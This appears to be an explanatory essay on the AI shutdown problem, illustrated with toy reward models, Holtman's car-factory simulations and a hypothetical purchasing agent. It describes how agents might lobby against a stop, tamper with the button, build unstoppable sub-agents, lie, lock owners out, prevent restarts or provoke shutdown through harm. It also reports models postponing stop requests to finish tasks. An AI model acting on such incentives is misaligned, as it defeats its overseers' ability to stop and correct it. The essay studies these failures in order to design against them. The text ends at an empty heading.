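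On day 10 the two functions would lead the purchasing agent to do very different things. If it only switches itself off, it halts in place, and the new database still lacks 4,000 customers. To abort, it would have to cancel the remaining pallets, stop the script and deal with the database before switching off. Solving the shutdown problem requires an agent that shuts down harmlessly and does nothing else, but an agent halfway through a risky job may not be able to meet both requirements. A pure shutdown function is therefore safe only if the agent has kept its work in a state it can abandon at any moment.

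The abort function is harder to write because it has to specify how much cleanup is enough. If it rewards cleanup too little, the agent leaves the script running. If it rewards cleanup too much, the agent might keep working for months to remove every trace of itself, or pay the landlord whatever he asks. Soares and colleagues suggest that even a policy of disposing of dangerous materials is vulnerable to "perverse instantiation", Nick Bostrom's term for satisfying an instruction's wording in a way that violates its intent. For example, an agent told to leave no unpaid bills could empty the firm's bank account to pay invoices that the owner disputes.

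### Off as a state worth zero for ever

Many formal models give the agent a reward at every step instead of one utility for the whole outcome. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 at the next step counts as 9 now.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts with a simple version of shutdown. An action called OFF takes the agent from any situation into a null state, which it never leaves and in which every reward is zero. The value of being off is therefore

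V(off) = 0 + γ·0 + γ²·0 + … = 0.

Nayebi presents this as an example of what goes wrong, not as a recommended design. An agent that expects a total reward above zero from continuing won't choose OFF. Suppose the purchasing agent gets a reward of 1 for each of its 20 remaining days of work. With γ = 0.9, continuing is worth about 8.8, so it keeps going. If the job is going badly and each day's reward is −1, continuing is worth about −8.8, and the agent switches itself off when the owner may most want it to finish.

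Zero is therefore not a neutral reward for the null state. Adding 2 to each working day's reward would switch the agent's preference from stopping to continuing, because the null state doesn't receive the extra 2. It would not change which supplier the agent prefers on any given day.

The zero state could serve as a U_S that applies only after the stop signal if the agent lost some utility, say 1, for each further step it ran. The agent would then switch off immediately, but it would also have a reason to prevent a restart, after which it would again lose 1 per step.

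The null state also contains no pallets, leases or customers. In Nayebi's more detailed model, each step after shutdown has a utility u_o, which can depend on the situation in which the agent stopped. A designer could therefore make stopping during the database move worse than stopping after it. The agent can also create sub-agents, which must obey shutdown requests too. But the model leaves out the central difficulty with persistent effects, because shutdown freezes the state of the world. No pallet arrives afterwards and no rent falls due. To represent the purchasing agent, the designer would have to work out all the later consequences in advance and include them in u_o.

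### Rewarding the final action

In their simplest model, Soares and colleagues score what the agent does last, using their test for which final actions count as shutting down. If Sh(a₂) means that the final action a₂ passes this test, then

U_S = c_high if Sh(a₂) is true, and c_low otherwise,

where c_high is any number greater than c_low. This has one advantage over rewarding the agent for being off. The purchasing agent gets c_high for the act of shutting down, even if the owner restarts it the next morning, so it gains nothing by locking her out.

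However, every action that passes the test gets the same score. If saving its logs before switching off and erasing them before switching off both count as shutting down, the agent has no reason to prefer saving them. Making all outcomes equally good causes the same problem over a larger set of outcomes. Whether the objective works depends on how well somebody has written Sh, and nobody can check every possible action of an agent that can send any email or run any program.

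Scoring only the final action is also not enough. An agent could build a successor that ignores shutdown commands, then turn off its own hardware and still receive c_high. Soares and colleagues therefore let U_S depend on the agent's first action as well, so that shutting down after building such a successor can score badly. In their three-step model, though, this can only influence the agent's choice of first action, which comes before the stop signal. At that point their correction term cancels U_S out, so the agent may build the successor anyway.

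*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) is more optimistic. It proposes giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down, and putting barriers in its way that people remove once it has done something useful. Part of the argument is that shutdown is easier to define than plausible alternative goals.

Making shutdown an agent's only goal may be easier than defining everything people value, but it could still be very hard. Persistent effects also make the proposal less attractive. A purchasing agent with this goal would have no reason to deal with a lease it leaves behind, unless it had to do so before it could be shut down. It would also have a reason to alarm its owner into stopping it early, if that were easier than doing the work.

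### Scoring the world after the stop

A third approach scores what happens in the world after the stop. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, does this with a simulated car factory run by an AI agent. At first people want petrol cars, which are cheaper to buy. Later they discover the disadvantages and press a button that means "stop petrol car production". The rewards at each step are:

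before the button: R_N = 2 × new petrol cars + 1 × new electric cars
after the button: R_S = −2 × new petrol cars + 1 × new electric cars

R_N and R_S serve as U_N and U_S. R_S counts every new petrol car, including those from a machine that the agent built earlier and no longer controls, so it can reflect a persistent effect. A similar function for the purchasing agent could penalize each unwanted pallet that arrives after the stop signal, which would give the agent a reason to cancel the standing order.

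The function's weakness is that it counts only what somebody thought to include. R_S would not count a factory making petrol engines, because it counts only finished cars. For the purchasing agent, somebody would have to decide how many unwanted pallets are as bad as one month's rent, or as one customer whose allergy is missing from the records.

Pressing Holtman's button also doesn't switch the agent off, since the agent goes on making electric cars. He compares the button to a new law banning the sale of petrol cars. The simulations therefore test whether an agent accepts a new objective and prepares for it, which is only part of shutdown.

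### The car factory

The factory runs for 25 steps. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for people to press the button earlier or later. If the agent doesn't interfere, they press it at the end of step 6. A setting for lobbying power, 0.6 in most runs, determines how many steps each act of lobbying moves the press.

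The uncorrected agent uses R_N before the press and R_S after it. When it has no lobbying power, it builds petrol cars for six steps and then switches to electric cars. At every other setting that Holtman reports, it lobbies for delay. Each extra step before the press earns 20 instead of 10, so by giving up one petrol car worth 2 to delay the press by 0.6 steps, the agent gains about 6 before discounting. When its lobbying power is 1.5 or more, it delays the press past the end of the factory's life.

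Holtman could remove the agent's incentive to lobby by raising the reward for an electric car after the press to exactly 2, so that each step earned 20 both before and after the press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. The purchasing agent's reward had to be set just as exactly, with a clean shutdown worth 100.

His solution is to have the agent calculate the balance itself when someone presses the button. At that moment it receives a one-off correction,

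f_c = V(R_N) − V(R_S),

where V(R_N) is what it could still earn if R_N stayed in force, and V(R_S) is what it can earn under R_S. If the press comes after step 6, 19 steps remain. With γ at 0.9, ten petrol cars a step would have been worth about 173 in total, and ten electric cars a step are worth about 86.5. The correction is the difference, 86.5, so the agent gets 173 either way.

The corrected agent never lobbied in the runs Holtman shows, even when one act of lobbying could move the button press by five steps. It built petrol cars for six steps and then electric cars.

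The correction that Soares and colleagues studied looks similar, but the agent calculates it from the point before its previous action, and part of it is an expected value assuming nobody presses the button. If the agent is certain that someone will press it, that assumption has a probability of zero and the expected value is undefined, as in division by zero. When Holtman simulated a version of that correction and used zero for the undefined value, the agent lobbied for delay.

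A drawback of indifference is that the corrected agent invests roughly as if the press will never happen, even though it knows exactly when the press is coming. In one run, it stopped production during step 6 to upgrade its petrol line, but people closed the line at the end of that step, so it never used the upgrade. A purchasing agent designed this way might sign a one-year lease the day before a stop it knew about.

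The corrected agent is also only indifferent to the button, so a small side benefit can lead it to tamper by pressing or disabling the button. It left the button alone when tampering cut that step's production by 1%, but tampered when doing so raised production by 1%. Holtman therefore relies on engineers to make tampering use a lot of resources. In one of his designs, a remote centre regularly sends signed permission to keep using R_N, and the agent treats a missing message as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to forge the signature or steal the key.

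### Keeping the means to shut down

An agent can be willing to shut down properly but no longer have the means. Holtman tested this by adding a physical process that would, at step 10, destroy the factory's ability to build electric cars. The agent could prevent this at step 3 by giving up one petrol car.

The uncorrected agent did so because it expected to need electric cars after the press. The corrected agent did not, so when people pressed the button after step 6, it built electric cars for three steps and was then idle for the rest of the run because it could build nothing more that R_S rewarded. It followed R_S after the press, but before the press it would not give up even one car to be able to follow R_S for longer.

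Holtman restores the missing concern by adding a penalty to R_N:

g_c = −10,000 if V(R_S) < 5, and 0 otherwise.

At each step, the penalty applies if the most an agent following R_S could earn from the current situation is below 5. The threshold is low, since a single step of electric car production earns 10.

The penalty doesn't depend on when anyone presses the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. It also applies in the imaginary future that the agent uses to calculate its correction, in which nobody ever presses the button, so it still influences the agent when the loss would come after the real press, as it does here. At step 3 the agent compares the loss of one petrol car, worth 2, with a penalty of 10,000 that begins seven steps later and comes to about 4,800 after discounting, and it gives up the car.

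Holtman therefore adds a sixth desideratum to the five from 2015. The agent must have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators (the parts through which it acts) it will need for its shutdown behaviour to be at least minimally successful. The purchasing agent would have to keep its login to the supplier's ordering system, a record of where the lease is, and enough money for any cancellation charges. An agent that was merely indifferent to the button would let the login expire if renewing it cost a dollar.

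The penalty resembles Yudkowsky's condition for an abortable plan, which requires a short, low-impact way to abort at every step. Holtman's version instead requires a continuation that scores at least 5 under R_S, and it penalizes violations without forbidding them.

### Stoppable and unstoppable assembly lines

The agent can also create something that keeps running after its own objective changes. In another set of runs, it can interrupt production to build a second assembly line, run by a sub-agent, that makes ten petrol cars a step. It can build either of two versions at the same price. One stops when the main agent sends it a signal, which takes one step to arrive, and the other keeps making petrol cars whatever happens.

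| Agent | Line it builds | Lobbying | Stop signal to the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Stoppable | For a later press | Just before the press |
| Corrected | Either | None | After the press, if the line can stop |
| Corrected, with the penalty | Stoppable | None | After the press |
| With 90% of the correction | Stoppable | Weak, for a later press | After the press |

The uncorrected agent manages the production line best. It expects to lose 20 a step under R_S if the second line keeps running, so it builds the line it can stop and sends the signal early enough to avoid even one step of unwanted production. But it also behaves worst towards the button, because expecting that loss gives it a reason to try to influence whether the button is pressed.

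The corrected agent doesn't care which line it builds. Both lines make the same number of petrol cars while the button is unpressed, and the correction compensates the agent for any later loss from the unstoppable line. As with the construction machinery, the agent would build the unstoppable version if it were even slightly cheaper.

Adding the penalty makes the agent choose the stoppable line again. Once the unstoppable line is running, the best an R_S agent can do is build ten electric cars a step while the line makes ten petrol cars. That earns 10 − 20 = −10 a step, below the threshold of 5. With the stoppable line and 19 steps left, the agent loses 20 in the first step while the signal travels, and ends up with about 66.5.

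The agent with the penalty still sends the signal only after the press, so the second line makes ten unwanted petrol cars. Until the press, the agent is maximising R_N, which rewards those cars. The purchasing agent would likewise keep placing orders until the stop signal, even if it knew the signal was coming.

With only 90% of the correction, the agent gives some weight to what happens after the press when it makes earlier decisions. This is enough to make it choose the stoppable line but also restores some of its incentive to lobby. No agent in these runs both avoids lobbying and stops the line in time.

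### Limits of the penalty

A threshold of 5 lets some unstoppable lines escape the penalty. Suppose an unstoppable line makes only two petrol cars a step. It reduces an R_S agent's reward by 4 a step, leaving 6 from its electric cars, which is above the threshold even in the last step. The penalty never applies, and the agent is again indifferent between this line and a stoppable one. Raising the threshold would penalize more of these lines, but a threshold above 10 would trigger the penalty in the last step of any run, even if the agent had built nothing unwanted. For the purchasing agent, a low threshold could allow a lease with an expensive exit, as long as the rest of the shutdown went well.

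Soares and colleagues object more generally that penalising an agent for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button gives it a reason to search for behaviour that does the same harm without meeting the definition of what is penalised. They think a program that searches this way is dangerous even if the search is likely to fail, and that designers should remove the bad incentive instead of adding another to oppose it.

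Holtman's penalty partly avoids this objection. It contains no list of forbidden acts and takes effect however the agent loses its ability to do well under R_S. The correction has already removed the agent's reason to resist the button. But the agent still has a reason to make V(R_S) look better than it is, for example by fooling the sensors that count electric cars. Holtman notes that a sensing system could mistake something car-like for a car, but leaves that problem out of his model.

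The size of a penalty also affects which bribes an agent will accept. In a different test, a creature called the Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars for giving up its correction function. The ordinary corrected agent refused four cars but accepted six, then started lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006.

A large penalty makes the agent harder to bribe but easier to threaten. Holtman points out that an attacker could demand two petrol cars in return for leaving the reward function alone, and the agent would hand them over even if the threat was not very credible. Two cars are worth 4, so the agent gains by complying if the chance of losing 10,000 is above 1 in 2,500. The penalty that protects shutdown should create the same weakness. A criminal might get money from the purchasing agent by threatening to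 block its access to the cancellation system, because the agent would value that access so highly.

### What toy simulations can show

A simulation this small is best at showing that a design fails, because a design that works in general has to work there too, even if the factory is unrealistic. In the trace, the corrected agent ignores the threat to its electric cars, which is enough to prove that indifference doesn't preserve the means of shutdown. Holtman also checked the simulator itself, and it reproduced the flaw that Soares and colleagues had predicted with their coin toss.

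Because good results in a few runs are weaker evidence than a proof, Holtman also proved that, under certain conditions, the agent with the correction and the penalty behaves exactly like an R_S agent once someone has pressed the button. One condition is that the agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function intact. Another is that the rest of the world can't react to which reward function the agent has.

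While trying to complete a proof, Holtman found that the second condition was important. Without it, the agent can gain by building a device that detects an agent running on R_S and sabotages its electric car production. The device does nothing to the real agent, which runs on the combined reward function. But it lowers the V(R_S) that the agent subtracts to calculate its correction, so the correction grows. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the gain. He designed an improved correction that removes this incentive.

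Nayebi proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the original desiderata across a certain class of environments. This seems to contradict Holtman's result, but the two concern different kinds of agent. Nayebi's environments include an action that replaces the agent's rewards with a larger constant, and the agent in the proof counts the larger rewards as a real gain. Holtman's agent judges any change by its current reward function, so it has no incentive to make future reward numbers larger.

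The six desiderata may be too weak even where the proofs hold. Holtman reports that he later found an agent that provably meets all six but may still lobby for other reasons. For sub-agents that work on only part of a task, he relies on an unproven expectation that advanced agents will prefer ones they can stop and redirect.

The simulations are weak evidence of how an agent built on a language model would behave. The simulated agent predicts the future perfectly, by running a copy of the program that simulates its world, and it maximises an explicit reward function. A purchasing agent doesn't know what the landlord will say, and its instructions are in ordinary language. The factory's R_S also has only two terms. The simulation can show what happens when an agent has a given shutdown objective, but not whether anyone could write a good one for a firm with suppliers, tenancies and customers.

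### Waiting until the stop to write the objective

Holtman agrees that designing an R_S for a safe full shutdown remains an open problem, partly because designers have to finish R_S before the agent starts. He thinks they can avoid this problem in practice by using R_S only to make the agent quickly accept authorised updates to R_N. The new R_N could then specify what to stop and in what order.

This would make the owner's task on day 10 much easier. She could simply give instructions to cancel the remaining pallets, return staff to the old database and keep the lease until she has spoken to the landlord, without defining shutdown in general. These things already exist, so she can refer to them directly, whereas a designer writing U_S before day 1 would have had to anticipate them.

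However, she can only give instructions about things she knows of, so the agent's record of its commitments matters as much as its objective. R_S also has to determine what the agent does while it waits for her. If she takes a day to write the update, an agent that keeps buying under the old R_N has not stopped in any useful sense, but one that does nothing leaves the customer records split for another day.

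Whether an update is enough also depends on what was wrong. Suppose the agent has been favouring one supplier because R_N gives too much weight to fast delivery. A new R_N corrects that, and the agent can safely wind up its own orders. But if it favours the supplier because it has misread the other suppliers' prices, it will make the same mistake under its new objective. The owner would then do better to halt it in place and write to the suppliers herself.

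## Incentives created by counting the effects an agent leaves behind

If an agent's shutdown utility function, U_S, leaves out what happens after the agent switches off, the agent has no reason to prevent harmful later effects. Including those effects in U_S gives the agent goals for the world after it stops, which it may pursue in ways nobody wanted.

### The dilemma step by step

The argument concerns an agent that can still act for a while after the stop signal. It has four premises:

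1. After the stop signal, the agent takes whichever action has the highest expected U_S.
2. U_S either depends on what happens after the agent has switched off, or it doesn't.
3. If it doesn't, two shutdowns that differ only in their later effects have the same score, so the agent has no reason to choose the less harmful one.
4. If it does, the agent prefers some later worlds to others, so it has a reason to do anything that makes a preferred one more likely.

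The agent therefore either neglects what it leaves behind or has a reason to keep influencing the world.

Suppose U_S subtracts 1 for each action the purchasing agent takes after the stop signal and ignores everything else. Cancelling the standing order takes one email, which lowers U_S by 1 and gains nothing, so the agent switches off with twenty pallets still to come. Now suppose U_S also subtracts 1 for each of those pallets that arrives. If the email has a 90% chance of ending the order, it prevents 18 deliveries on average, so the agent sends it. But a second email, falsely claiming that the firm is about to go bankrupt, might raise the chance to 99%. That would prevent another 1.8 deliveries on average and lower U_S by only 1 for the extra action, so the penalty that makes the agent cancel the order also makes it lie.

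The third premise follows from how the agent chooses. The fourth is also true, but an agent can have a reason to influence the world without doing harm. An agent with few tools can't do much, and a designer who anticipated lying could set a penalty of 5 for each lie. The dilemma shows only that a U_S which deals with the effects an agent leaves behind also gives the agent something to pursue, not that every U_S is unsafe.

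Counting the effects an agent leaves behind can also change what it does before the stop signal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. If the agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed, it will try to cause one. A U_S that counts lasting effects can easily create such a preference. For example, once the purchasing agent has signed the lease, a stop scores worse than it would have the day before.

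The proof needs six assumptions. Five concern how consistently the agent ranks its options and how it plans ahead. The sixth is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Thorstad questions how much the theorem shows about an agent that someone has asked to stop. He argues that the request is evidence that continuing would go badly, and that an agent that respects people's wishes would not be indifferent to defying them. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to.

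That is a good reply for the period after the request. It helps less before the request, when the agent can see that its lease would make a stop expensive. The correction terms described earlier are meant to remove the resulting preference against being stopped. Holtman's agent with only 90% of the correction built a stoppable assembly line but also lobbied weakly. This is toy-model evidence that concern for what is left behind and interference with the button can come from the same source.

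### Making sure the agent stays off

If U_S rewards the agent for being off, a restart is a later effect that the agent has a reason to prevent. In a thought experiment from Arbital, an AI leaves behind a system to guard its own shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) adds hypothetical variations in which an AI might start other AIs to check that it is really off, or delay its shutdown while it rearranges the world so that the plan can't fail.

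The agent might also help other AIs shut down. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent should treat its own decision as evidence of what similar agents will decide, so if it helps them switch off, it can expect them to help it in return. Conitzer suggests that changing the goal to shutting down "without outside help from other AIs" might be enough to prevent this.

In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson call the general pattern entrenchment. It arises when an agent maximises expected utility, gets utility only from reaching its goal, and never gives any possible event a probability of exactly zero. Such an agent always sees some chance of failure, so another precaution always helps.

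A penalty for each action limits the precautions an agent will take to stay off. If staying off is worth 100 and each action carries a penalty of 1, the agent takes only precautions that raise its chance of staying off by more than one percentage point per action. In the earlier example, deleting the backups and changing the owner's password raised the chance from 95% to 99%. That increase is worth 4 and the two actions carry a total penalty of 2, so the agent would still lock her out. Raising the value of staying off makes smaller risks worth guarding against. Holtman similarly argues that a large penalty for losing a reward function could lead an agent to build defences against giant meteorites.

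### Prolonging the winding down

An agent that has to minimise its remaining effects may have to keep running to do so. If U_S counts each month's rent on the warehouse, and each month there is a small chance of persuading the landlord to end the lease, the purchasing agent has a reason to keep running for a year. Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown includes any subagents, so an agent that kept running until it met the definition would never stop if it had created even one subagent that nobody could stop.

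Rewarding progress makes the problem worse. Suppose U_S gives 10 for switching off and 1 for each cancellation the agent sends beforehand. The agent would earn 1 for a single email cancelling the whole standing order, but 20 for twenty emails that each cancel one pallet. It could even place new orders just to cancel them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove a related result in a model with three states. The agent waits in an ordinary state until it reaches an intermediate state, which has a small negative reward but leads to a goal with a large positive reward. It then returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100, the intermediate state gives −1, and the agent has a 1% chance per step of moving from the ordinary state to the intermediate one. A full round takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of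 99, or nearly 1 per step.

Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads somewhere good. A round now appears to earn 105, still only about 1 a step, whereas staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 5 a step. So the agent stays there permanently and actually loses 1 every step. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach, even a slight confusion of this kind produces the worst possible average result. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a final shutdown, which happens only once, but a designer might also reward tidying up as if it were the goal rather than a means.

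Some current AI models postpone a stop to finish their work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work and asked seven models to respond. They ran 63,000 tests using two sets of benchmark tasks and one set of real conversations with software developers. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the trusted operator.

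The models failed to stop in 0.8% and 3.6% of tests on the two benchmarks and in 1.4% of tests on developer conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7%, on Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line tasks. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In a benchmark test, Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". In another reply, Kimi treated a budget warning that told it to stop as a reason to apply its fix quickly.

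On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, failures rose from 0.3% early in the recording to 1.2% near the end, and replies claiming that the work was nearly finished became more common. On Terminal-Bench 2, however, failures were least common near the end. The reasons models give may not be their real ones, and in 18.5% of the failures in developer conversations, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. None of the models had an objective that counted later effects, so the results show only that unfinished work can already make a model less likely to follow an instruction to stop.

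### Declining useful work that takes a long time

An agent that looks ahead to U_S may avoid commitments that U_S would penalize after a stop. Suppose the warehouse lease is worth 50 to the firm if nobody stops the agent, the chance of a stop is 10%, and U_S subtracts 600 for a lease that outlasts the agent. Signing has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 600 = −15, so the agent doesn't sign. If the firm would lose only 100, the expected value is 35, and the owner would have wanted the warehouse. U_S is likely to overstate the loss in this way whenever it counts the rent but not the use that staff would still get from the building.

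No experiment in this literature seems to test an agent in this position. The closest evidence concerns another way of reducing resistance to shutdown, which Thorstad criticises for its "safety tax", the performance it gives up for safety. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference about how long they run, only about what they achieve in a given time. Their agents move around a grid collecting coins and can press a button that delays the end of the game.

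Thorstad accepts that the method works as intended, but a fully neutral agent chooses the short and the long game equally often, however many coins the long one offers. If the short game had 1 coin and the long one 100, it would collect 50.5 on average instead of 100. A purchasing agent trained this way would have no reason to prolong its wind-down. But if it could choose when its job ended, it might end a ten-day job on day 2.

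### Moving effects outside the count

Holtman describes a sub-agent that runs a line making petrol engines instead of whole cars. His function R_S counts only finished cars, so none of his simulated designs would have a reason to give this line an off switch. He didn't simulate the engine line, but this follows from the definition of R_S.

The factory agent in this example isn't hiding anything, but an agent would exploit the gap if moving an effect out of the count were easier than ending it. If the purchasing agent loses points for each pallet that reaches the firm's storeroom, it can ask the supplier to deliver to the new warehouse instead. The supplier might refuse a cancellation but will probably accept a change of address.

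Holtman considers penalizing an agent for every sub-agent it created that nobody can stop. The designer would then have to define "created" and "stop" without leaving loopholes. He also suggests keeping parts for stoppable sub-agents always cheaper than parts for unstoppable ones, which would work even if the agent's objective ignored whether sub-agents can be stopped. But this approach depends on society controlling the market, and the agent could still build its own parts.

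Defining the agent is also difficult. Commenting on a draft of *Shutdown seeking AI*, the writer Gwern asked what it would mean for a group of cooperating language-model agents to switch "itself" off. It could mean ending one session, ending all of them or deleting every copy of the model, possibly including slightly altered copies. Goldstein and Robinson raise a similar worry. An AI might decide it ceases to exist when it splits in two, so copying itself would count as shutting down. If it instead believed it was identical to all its copies, it might cause enormous destruction to make sure none survived.

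### Interfering with people who carry on

Counting more of the effects an agent leaves behind creates a different problem. Holtman imagines that the factory agent started and pays for a hobby club, whose members build petrol engines for fun, and that the engines go into the agent's cars. After the button press, the agent would probably stop paying. He asks whether it would also have the right to disband the club, and whether it would have to stop members who started a new one with their own money.

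If U_S counted every petrol engine that existed because of something the agent once did, the agent would have a reason to do both. This is a thought experiment about what a function should include, and Holtman leaves the questions open. The purchasing agent could face a smaller version of this situation. Suppose the storeroom manager likes the goods in the first ten pallets and orders twenty more himself. A U_S that subtracts 1 for every further pallet from that supplier gives the agent as much reason to block his order as to cancel its own.

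### An AI whose only goal is to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson propose an AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown, which avoids the need to count the effects it leaves behind. To get useful work from it, people might lock the off button in a safe that opens only with a cryptographic code, and offer access in exchange for completed tasks. If the AI learned to break the code without doing the work, it would use that ability to switch itself off.

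The best argument for the proposal is that shutting down is an easy goal to reach and leaves little to do afterwards. An AI that has to make a thousand paperclips can keep doubting its count, making more and checking again. An AI that has shut down can't take further precautions, so any entrenchment has to happen beforehand. An AI also can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, since it would have to be running to believe anything.

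The goal also works as a tripwire. Conitzer describes two sandboxes (restricted computer environments), one inside the other. The AI works in the inner one, and the off button is just outside it. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any ability worth worrying about would let the AI reach the button. For example, if people fear that the AI might gain unrestricted access to the web, visiting a particular website could switch it off.

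Conitzer shows informally that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI this way if four assumptions hold:

- For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to reach the button.
- People test an AI between these two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That AI presses the button immediately.
- People then stop building stronger AIs.

He calls the assumptions strong and uses them mainly to show what could go wrong.

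#### Restarting the AI

The main objection to giving an AI the goal of shutting down is that people can turn it back on. One commenter on the draft suggested that an AI seeking permanent shutdown might first disempower humanity so that nobody could restart it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might block this attempt, so switching off would be the more reliable choice. In the published version, they add that people who notice the attempt can always let the AI shut down instead.

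These two replies work against each other. Suppose switching off immediately has a 95% chance of lasting, and disabling everyone who could restart the AI raises this to 99.9%. If the AI has to keep running after a failed attempt, an attempt is worth making only if it has more than about a 95% chance of success. But if people switch the AI off after a failed attempt, and that shutdown has a 94% chance of lasting, an attempt is worth making if it has more than about a 17% chance of success. The AI would therefore be less likely to attack if people threatened to keep it running, but carrying out that threat would leave a dangerous machine running.

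Giving an AI the goal of shutting down temporarily would remove its reason to prevent a restart. But Goldstein and Robinson point out that the AI might then set up defences against anyone who tried to disable it permanently while it was off. Training could also go wrong and produce an AI whose goal was to shut down as many times as possible.

#### Provoking people into pressing the button

An AI that wants people to switch it off can also behave badly until they do. One commenter noted that killing thousands of people would certainly get it switched off. Another pointed out that most AIs have something to lose by making threats, because people may respond by shutting them down, but a shutdown-seeking AI wants that response.

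The draft's reply was that successful manipulation would do people no significant harm, since it would only lead to a shutdown. That overlooks the harm an AI might do to get people's attention. The published version instead proposes a "slow shutdown", in which people respond to bad behaviour by reducing the AI's computing power until it is almost off. The AI could then do little more to hurry them, so it should reach its goal sooner by doing the work.

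A slow shutdown would deter an AI that had to keep misbehaving to get a result, but not one that had already started a process to produce it. For example, the purchasing agent could write a script that sent insulting emails to every supplier each night, and then wait. Reducing the agent's computing power wouldn't stop the script. If the script stopped only when the agent did, the owner would have a strong reason to switch the agent off completely.

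The commenter who raised the problem of threats also saw an advantage in a shutdown-seeking AI, which people could trust to keep its side of a bargain because turning it off would end the harm it was doing. This doesn't hold if the harm comes from effects that persist after the AI stops.

#### What happens after it shuts down

Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that a shutdown-seeking AI might create other AIs with different goals. They expect it to make them shutdown-seeking too, because it would face the same safety problems as human designers. But human designers want a safe AI because they have to live with it, whereas the shutdown-seeking AI will be off. Its goal gives it a reason to avoid creating sub-agents that might interfere with its shutdown, but no reason to care what they do afterwards.

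The proposal also has a practical drawback. Without barriers, the AI shuts down as soon as it can. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful.

An AI facing barriers to switching itself off might spend its time looking for a way past them. Conitzer thinks designers can solve this by making it clearly better for the AI to give up after a short search. He also worries that people could rely on an AI for years before it worked out how to switch itself off. He would therefore choose puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

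Goldstein and Robinson suggest avoiding the loss of usefulness by using shutdown-seeking AIs to test a development process and then releasing AIs with other goals. The released AIs would have no reason to provoke people into stopping them, but they would also have no tripwire. This seems the most sensible use of the idea, because an AI in a closed test leaves little behind when it stops, while a purchasing agent leaves signed contracts.

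### Four ways to limit the count

A designer who wants U_S to include some later effects could use any of four remedies, which narrow what U_S counts or change what it rewards. They remove different incentives.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Count only what the agent owns | Interfering with other people's projects | Guarding against a restart, prolonging the winding down, giving property away |
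| Cap the score | Endless precautions and tidying up | Neglect of anything beyond the cap |
| Count effects for a limited time | Guarding against a restart for ever | Postponing effects until the time is up |
| Reward an act, not a state of the world | Guarding against a restart, interfering with others | Neglect of later effects, faking the act |

#### Ownership

Holtman suggests starting with property rights to set boundaries. Stopping could mean minimising basic physical measures, such as motion, within what the agent owns. The hobby club would be free to continue with its own money and building.

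This measure suits a factory better than an office. The purchasing agent owns nothing, so the firm's property would have to count as the agent's. Pallets that the supplier still owns would not count, and neither would the lease, because it involves no motion. If the firm sells frozen food, its freezers would count, so switching them off would improve the score. The agent could also stop any effect from counting by giving it away, for instance by handing the nightly script to another company.

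#### Caps

Goldstein and Robinson explain why a simple cap on a goal isn't enough. An AI that gets no extra credit beyond a thousand paperclips will still make more in case it has miscounted. Asking for exactly a thousand removes the reason to make extra ones, but the AI may still keep recounting them.

A threshold on the probability of staying off works better, but the designer has to choose it carefully. Suppose again that just switching off gives the purchasing agent a 95% chance of staying off, and that each action carries a small penalty. With a threshold of 90%, the agent only switches off, but with a threshold of 97%, it locks the owner out first.

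Capping the agent's loss from the effects it leaves behind would make it more willing to take on long-running work. If the most it could lose from the lease were 100 instead of 600, it would sign. However, if its total loss is capped at 10 and it expects ten pallets to arrive whatever it does, those ten already bring the loss to the cap, so it has no reason to prevent the other ten.

#### Time limits

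If U_S counts effects for only 30 days after the stop, the agent has no reason to prevent a restart once those 30 days are over. Goldstein and Robinson think goals tied to a specific date may be particularly resistant to entrenchment, unless the AI is unsure of the current date.

The limit also distorts the agent's choices. Suppose the landlord offers to end the lease for two months' rent. The agent counts only one month's rent if the lease continues, so it refuses an offer that would save the firm about nine months' rent. It could also ask the supplier to hold all twenty pallets until day 31.

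An enforced deadline for the agent's own activity, like the three hours allowed for the database move, keeps it from prolonging the wind-down but doesn't change what it tries to do before then.

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Benavoli and colleagues propose a stricter approach, which ranks obeying a shutdown command above every other objective, however much is at stake. They prove that an ordinary utility scale can't express the rule that an agent must never disobey such a command. If the penalty for disobeying is 10,000, a task worth 10,001 is enough to justify disobeying, and a larger penalty only raises the value a task needs.

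An agent with this ranking would consider the effects it leaves behind only when choosing between ways of stopping that obeyed the command equally well. If the command meant stopping at once, the agent couldn't spend even a minute cancelling the standing order. The method therefore works only if, in the paper's words, "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state". At the firm, the staff would have to handle it.

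#### Rewarding an act

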